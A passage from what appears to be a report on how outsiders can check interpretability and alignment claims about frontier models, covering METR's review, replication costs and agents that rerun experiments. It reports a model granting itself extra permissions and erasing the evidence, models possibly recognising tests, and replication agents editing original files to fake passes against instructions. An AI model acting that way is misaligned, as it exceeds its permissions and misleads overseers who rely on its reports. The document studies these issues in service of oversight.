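Natural language autoencoders avoid one of these problems because they aren't asked leading questions. An oracle asked whether a model suspects a test can guess "yes", whereas a verbaliser has to mention the suspicion unprompted. But like an oracle, a verbaliser is a capable language model that can recover nearby text, so the test with identical words would be a useful check on it too.

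### Why these readings affect safety decisions

Until recently, a developer could learn much of what a model was considering by reading its written reasoning. Lindsey warned in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from the long-term goal of fully understanding models towards monitoring them and investigating incidents.

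Developers already use such readings in audits. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. If that description is right, the model was being deceptive, but if the motive came from the verbaliser, the model may only have been tidying up.

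The seriousness of an incident can also depend on what the model believed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security evaluations, one of them involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The researchers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model that realised the systems were real and continued would be much more worrying than one that mistakenly believed it was attacking a simulation.

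Anthropic's case for the safety of its models also depends partly on how they behave in tests. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from the company's alignment assessment that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### METR's review

Outsiders can review a developer's evidence without replicating its findings. METR, an independent evaluation group, did this for the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during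 Anthropic's review.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. But METR thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples in the internal report that Anthropic left out of the public one.

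No experiment on Gemma could have revealed those examples. But METR had only a document to work from, so it could not rerun an autoencoder, inspect activations or check any internal measurement. It could still judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the measurements.

METR has had more evidence in other reviews. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, using nonpublic evidence and its own measurements of the model's abilities. METR's staff had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, but readers still have to trust its judgement of evidence they cannot see.

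| Question | Replication on open models | Review of the internal report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool find information that is really in the activations? | Yes, for the models tested | Only if the report includes a suitable test |
| Did Anthropic leave out unfavourable examples? | Cannot tell | Can tell, if the internal report includes them |
| Did Opus 4.6 show signs of suspecting tests? | Cannot tell | Can assess Anthropic's evidence but not repeat the measurement |
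| Can other researchers repeat the check? | Yes | Only those with the same access |

A reviewer with access to Opus 4.6 and its autoencoder could repeat the measurement and confirm Anthropic's count. But if the verbaliser was inferring suspicion from the text, the reviewer would get the same misleading count. Experiments on models with planted beliefs can expose that error and do not require access to Claude.

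## What independent checking requires

An outsider who wants to test a claim about a model's internals needs a model they can inspect, enough computing power to run it and, for many methods, a trained dictionary of features. They also need a full description of the original experiment, because missing details can hinder a replication as much as a lack of hardware.

### Models and computing power

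Some open models are now close to the frontier. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The model finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Anyone can download the weights, but few people can run a model this large.

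The first limit is memory. A model's weights take up roughly

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per weight / 8

At the common precision of 16 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes of memory and fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. A model with 14 billion needs 28 gigabytes, which is too much for that card. Presumably for this reason, *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a card modified to hold 48 gigabytes for some of its work on a model of that size. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes, or two 80-gigabyte data-centre cards. Kimi K3 would fill 35 of those cards even at 8 bits per parameter.

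Computing time is fairly inexpensive if a replication requires no training. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues needed about 75 GPU-hours (hours of work by one GPU) for their main experiments on a 32-billion-parameter model, about 30 to repeat them on a 70-billion-parameter model, and about 21 on a 72-billion-parameter model. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, all of this would cost less than $400. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which tests claims about what individual attention heads do, reports a total of 60 to 80 GPU-hours. Researchers may not need a GPU for the smallest models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes tracing circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia on ordinary processors.

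Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used about 600 GPU-hours over the whole project, and only about a fifth of that went into the experiments they reported. A replicator who has to find working settings again may need several times the compute that the reported experiments used.

The LessWrong post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* shows how hardware and budget can limit a replication. It repeated Lindsey's concept-injection experiment on eight rented H100s. These have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, but the model needs 810 at 16 bits, so the replication used 8-bit weights. The budget also allowed only two concepts, compared with Lindsey's 50. In 400 trials with an injection, the model never met Lindsey's four conditions. The post tentatively concludes that introspection depends on Anthropic's training methods, or on those methods combined with scale.

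Lederman and Mahowald had more success with the same model, which reported injections fairly often at layer 30 but rarely at layer 70. The post tested layers 70, 84, 90 and 100, because the best layer in Claude was about two-thirds of the way through. Its negative result may therefore come from testing the wrong layers. This is not certain, because the two studies scored replies differently, but a few trials at layer 30 would test it.

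Researchers without eight H100s can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free shared service funded by the US National Science Foundation. It keeps large open models running and lets researchers read and change their activations remotely. As NDIF's *The Fabric* explains, many users share one loaded copy of a model and send it short jobs, some of which take a fraction of a second. Researchers can develop an experiment on a small model at home, then send the same code to a large one. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the hosted models, and NDIF also offers DeepSeek-R1 models. Users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one, but the underlying software, NNsight, is available worldwide.

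Models with a trillion parameters require much more. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording 3 billion activations from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, K3's trillion-parameter predecessor. The recording took about six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each, or roughly 480 GPU-hours, and filled about 33 terabytes of disk. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the recordings and used its features to steer the model.

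| Resources | Largest model, roughly | Reported example | Claims a researcher can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer card (16 to 24 GB) | 10 billion parameters | Jacopin's rhyme tests on four models | Whether a method works; whether a mechanism exists in some small model |
| One or two data-centre cards (80 GB or more each) | 70 billion | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues: 21 to 75 GPU-hours per model | How common a mechanism is across families and sizes |
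| Eight data-centre cards, or a free NDIF account | 400 billion | Lederman and Mahowald's injections into Llama 3.1 405B | Whether a finding persists in very large models |
| Dozens of data-centre cards | Over a trillion | Goodfire: 480 GPU-hours to record one layer | Whether an open model near the frontier has the mechanism |
| Access inside the developer | The closed model itself | Anthropic's own studies | What one named closed model does |

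A larger budget is not enough to reach the last row. Someone who could run Kimi K3 would have a better stand-in for Claude than someone with Gemma 2 2B, but would still not be studying Claude itself.

### Trained dictionaries

Besides the model, feature-based methods need a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, and most outsiders use one that someone else trained. Ronge and colleagues, for instance, used the public collection Llama Scope.

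The most complete collection is Google DeepMind's, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues describe in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). It includes autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Unlike the first Gemma Scope, it also includes some versions trained from different random seeds, so researchers can check which features recur. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the release, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data during the project, far more than an independent researcher could.

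| Collection | Models | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall and colleagues) | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Autoencoders and transcoders for every layer; cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models only |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7 to 35 billion | Autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Autoencoders for every layer |
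| circuit-tracer | Several families, up to 14 billion | Transcoders |
| Goodfire's R1 release | DeepSeek R1, 671 billion | Two autoencoders |

The data used to train a dictionary can also limit what outsiders can check. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes training dictionaries on the company's in-house data, so outsiders cannot retrain them on the same text to see which features are stable. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents another set for Qwen3 models, trained on a public collection of educational web pages, so outsiders can run that check on it.

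A hobbyist can train a small dictionary. Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B* reports training an autoencoder with 16,384 features for one layer in about four hours on one consumer graphics card. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports about three hours for a single-layer transcoder on an H200, a newer data-centre card. Five sets covering every layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours, or 28 hours per set. Training runs and searches for good settings on just one of that model's layers took about 300 hours.

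Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used for its best-known results on Haiku, take much more compute to train. Their features write to several layers, so a model with L layers requires L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices, or 136 for the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B and 1,953 for the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. This is why McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for their two smallest models.

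Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features per layer. The model's residual stream has 2,048 numbers, so each matrix in the transcoder has about 134 million weights. The whole transcoder has about 20 billion weights, compared with roughly 1 billion in the model it explains. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s. The stored activations would have filled about 20 terabytes, but the researchers compressed them to about 4 and lost some accuracy as a result.

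Draye and colleagues had to build their own training system because, as they note, companies such as Anthropic do not release theirs. They published it, along with tools for labelling features and drawing attribution graphs.

People who cannot run a model can still check some claims about its features. Few independent researchers can run DeepSeek R1, so Goodfire released its two autoencoders for the model with databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly (Goodfire, *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*). Anyone with a laptop can compare a feature's label with those passages. Anthropic could publish similar databases for Claude, although outsiders would have to trust that the databases were complete.

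### What the original paper has to report

Missing details, such as the steering strength, made Anthropic's rhyme study harder to repeat. Experience with open models suggests a longer list of what researchers should publish:

- The strength of each intervention and the length of the vector it multiplies. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) calls the missing length a "silent reproducibility hazard". In Gemma Scope every feature direction has length 1, but among the Llama Scope features in that study the lengths ranged from 0.87 to 2.14. Multiplying both of those directions by 10 gives pushes of 8.7 and 21.4.
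- The tokens at which the researchers intervened, and all the strengths they tried. Goodfire found that steering R1 from the start of its reasoning failed. It worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". For some features, increasing the strength too far made R1 return to its original behaviour.
- The probabilities without the intervention.
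- Every prompt the researchers tried, including the failures, so that readers can tell a common effect from a rare one.
- The numbers behind each figure and summary. Anthropic's 70% success rate on 25 poems works out at 17.5 poems, so the figure must be rounded or count something other than poems. A list of results would show which.
- The hardware, software versions and numerical precision. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* reports small differences in activations between types of GPU and versions of the software.

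Baseline probabilities matter because the same injection can change a model's answers to some questions much more than others. Suppose an injection adds 2 to the model's score for "yes" relative to "no", which multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 7.4. If the model was undecided, "yes" rises from 50% to 88%. If it was almost sure of "no", "yes" rises from 0.1% to 0.7%, and a researcher who collects 100 replies will probably see no change. *Introspection or entropy?* attributes much of the effect of concept injection on open models to such differences in confidence. It therefore recommends comparing shifts in the scores rather than the share of "yes" answers. Outsiders can do that for Claude only if Anthropic publishes the probabilities.

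Developers could publish most of this without putting their secrets at risk. Steering strengths and baseline probabilities reveal almost nothing about a model's weights, and a full list of prompts takes only time to prepare.

### Places to publish a replication

Researchers have little reason to replicate work if nobody will publish the result. To address this, BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) introduced a special track for peer-reviewed papers of up to six pages that repeat established interpretability results. The organisers acknowledged that such work is usually hard to publish, and asked for controls, effect sizes and tests on further models and datasets.

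The BlackboxNLP workshop's Reproducibility Challenge invited participants to re-examine published papers by strengthening the baselines, removing parts of a method to see which ones matter, trying other models and tasks, or improving the evaluation. The workshop welcomed negative results and suggested NDIF as one way to run the tests. Submissions closed at the end of July, ahead of the October workshop in Budapest.

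The challenge suits papers about open models best. Participants who removed parts of a method, for instance, were to use the original code, which outsiders often do not have for work on closed models. Outsiders can still test whether findings about closed models hold in other models.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier competition to locate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, using a common benchmark. Few teams took part. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuits track, and one team entered two methods in the track on finding variables in a model's activations. The benchmark makes methods easy to compare, and its leaderboard remains open, but it does not test any particular published finding.

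Lan and colleagues cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared. Lan and colleagues propose a permanent platform where researchers can post critiques, replications and partial results at any time, and where experts can turn the practices that work into guidelines. They also propose a system that records which arguments each claim depends on.

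When Jacopin withdrew an earlier finding about where small models plan their rhymes, such a record could have been used to warn anyone whose argument rested on that finding. But the proposal would not produce any replications by itself. Somebody would have to pay people to run them and to keep the records up to date.

### Agents that rerun experiments

AI agents could do some of this work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a system on Anthropic's Claude Code that reads an interpretability project, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether they hold for new models or data. They applied it to 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten written by people. Of the 20 AI-produced projects, half replicated known results and half answered open questions.

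Three human experts checked the same projects with the same checklists, one expert per project, and agreed with the agents on more than 80% of the judgements. The agents caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found, and reported another 51 that the experts had not.

It is unclear how many of those 51 were real. If all were, the agents found 118 of 138 failures and the experts only 87. If none were, 43% of the agents' reports were false alarms. The experts rated the agents' assessments above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests most were sound. But the experts also co-wrote the paper, and they rated only one of the three runs on each project. The system counted an item as a failure if any run flagged it, which catches more real problems but produces more false alarms.

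The agents found some things that would be hard to find by reading a paper. One project reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full model's, but the agents got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, an undisclosed limit. When Bai and colleagues stopped their system from running code, or from seeing it at all, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45%.

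More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. AI agents produced most of the projects, and the checks covered problems as minor as repeated code, so this does not mean that 90% of interpretability findings are wrong. But the human-written projects also had serious gaps. One lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper, and another included a file that would not open.

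The agents also made errors that matter for their use as referees. In early runs, they sometimes edited the original files to justify a pass, although their instructions forbade it. Bai and colleagues then restricted access to the files and had a separate agent check the reproduced results. Replications of frontier findings also depend on tests on new models, and human experts considered some of the agents' tests of this kind too shallow. For instance, an agent might check only whether the early layers of another model had a similar general function.

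The agents' main advantage is speed. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than three for human-written projects. The agents usually took less than 30 minutes for agent-generated projects and about an hour for human-written ones. Agents could therefore screen every workshop submission for code that does not run or results that do not match. They cannot rerun Anthropic's experiments on Haiku because they also lack the weights.

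### Degrees of independence

The people who tested Anthropic's findings had very different relationships with the company. Anthropic's staff can examine Claude's internals, and some have corrected earlier work, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did with crosscoders. But Anthropic decides what to publish.

Studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme, such as Hanna and Ameisen's on rhymes and Macar and colleagues' on introspection, are partly independent of Anthropic. Hanna and Ameisen were more sceptical about rhyme planning than Maar and colleagues were, so affiliation did not dictate the result.

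Companies can also invite outsiders to comment. Dehaene and colleagues discussed Anthropic's work on the J-lens with Lindsey over several rounds in May and June 2026, and the company revised its report partly in response to their questions. Such discussions can improve a paper before publication, but the commentators depended on Anthropic for evidence about Claude. Neel Nanda's replication did not have this limitation because it used an open model. Nanda works for a competitor, so his replication is independent of Anthropic but not of the industry.

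Groups with no ties to a developer have the least reason to favour a particular answer, but they need other funding. Draye and colleagues list German government grants and several philanthropic funders, and the Canadian and Ontario governments provided part of their computing resources.

Groups that work independently may still use the same tools, and a flaw in a shared set of transcoders can give all of them the same wrong result. A second implementation helps guard against this. According to Neuronpedia, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme built the circuit-tracer library, and the non-profit group EleutherAI independently wrote its own software for attribution graphs.

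Grading creates another dependence. The Llama 405B post used a Claude model to judge the replies, and Bai and colleagues' agents run on Claude Code. A model might judge claims about its own family too generously, although neither study provides evidence that this happened. Grading a sample by hand, or with another developer's model, would be an easy precaution.

### Access to closed models

In the comments on the Llama 405B post, its author and a reader agreed that the decisive test would be on Claude, and the author noted that only someone at Anthropic could run it. The checklist for papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, reproduced in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), allows authors to limit access to a closed model, for example to registered users, but says other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability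 research on its own website, where the checklist doesn't apply.

One option may be an interface that lets researchers work on a model's internals without receiving its weights. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NNsight as this kind of interface. In its example, a researcher sends a prompt to a model with a trillion parameters, replaces the activations at one layer, and asks for an attention pattern and the final scores. NDIF built the system for open models, but a developer could run something similar on its own servers.

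Unrestricted access of this kind would be a security risk, because activations can reveal weights. Suppose one part of a model multiplies its input by a secret 2×2 matrix W. Sending in (1, 0) returns the first column of W, and sending in (0, 1) returns the second. For a part with 2,048 inputs, 2,048 suitable queries would be enough to copy the matrix exactly. Someone who can edit the activations might also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

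A developer could reduce both risks by running specific experiments for outsiders instead of giving them general access. For concept injection, an outsider could submit the concepts, layers, strengths and prompts. The developer would screen the prompts for harmful requests, run the trials, and return the replies with the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The outsider would never see the model's activations. To make selective reporting harder, the outsider could publish the full list of trials before submitting it and require a result for each one.

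Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer ran the experiment as described. An independent evaluator such as METR could watch a sample of the runs, which would give it more evidence than the internal report it reviewed in October.

Cost is a weaker objection for experiments of this size. Even if experiments on a frontier model took 20 times as many GPU-hours as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used for their main experiments, the total would be 1,500 hours, or $4,500 at the assumed price. Engineering may cost more. To record activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire had to modify the software that runs it to track which activations belong to which prompt, because such software saves time by merging prompts from different users and splitting long ones. A developer that already does interpretability research has presumably solved this for its own staff, but would still have to build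 a secure version for outsiders.

Developers would also need to keep old models available. Even a researcher with full access to every current Claude model could not repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku unless Anthropic ran the retired model again.
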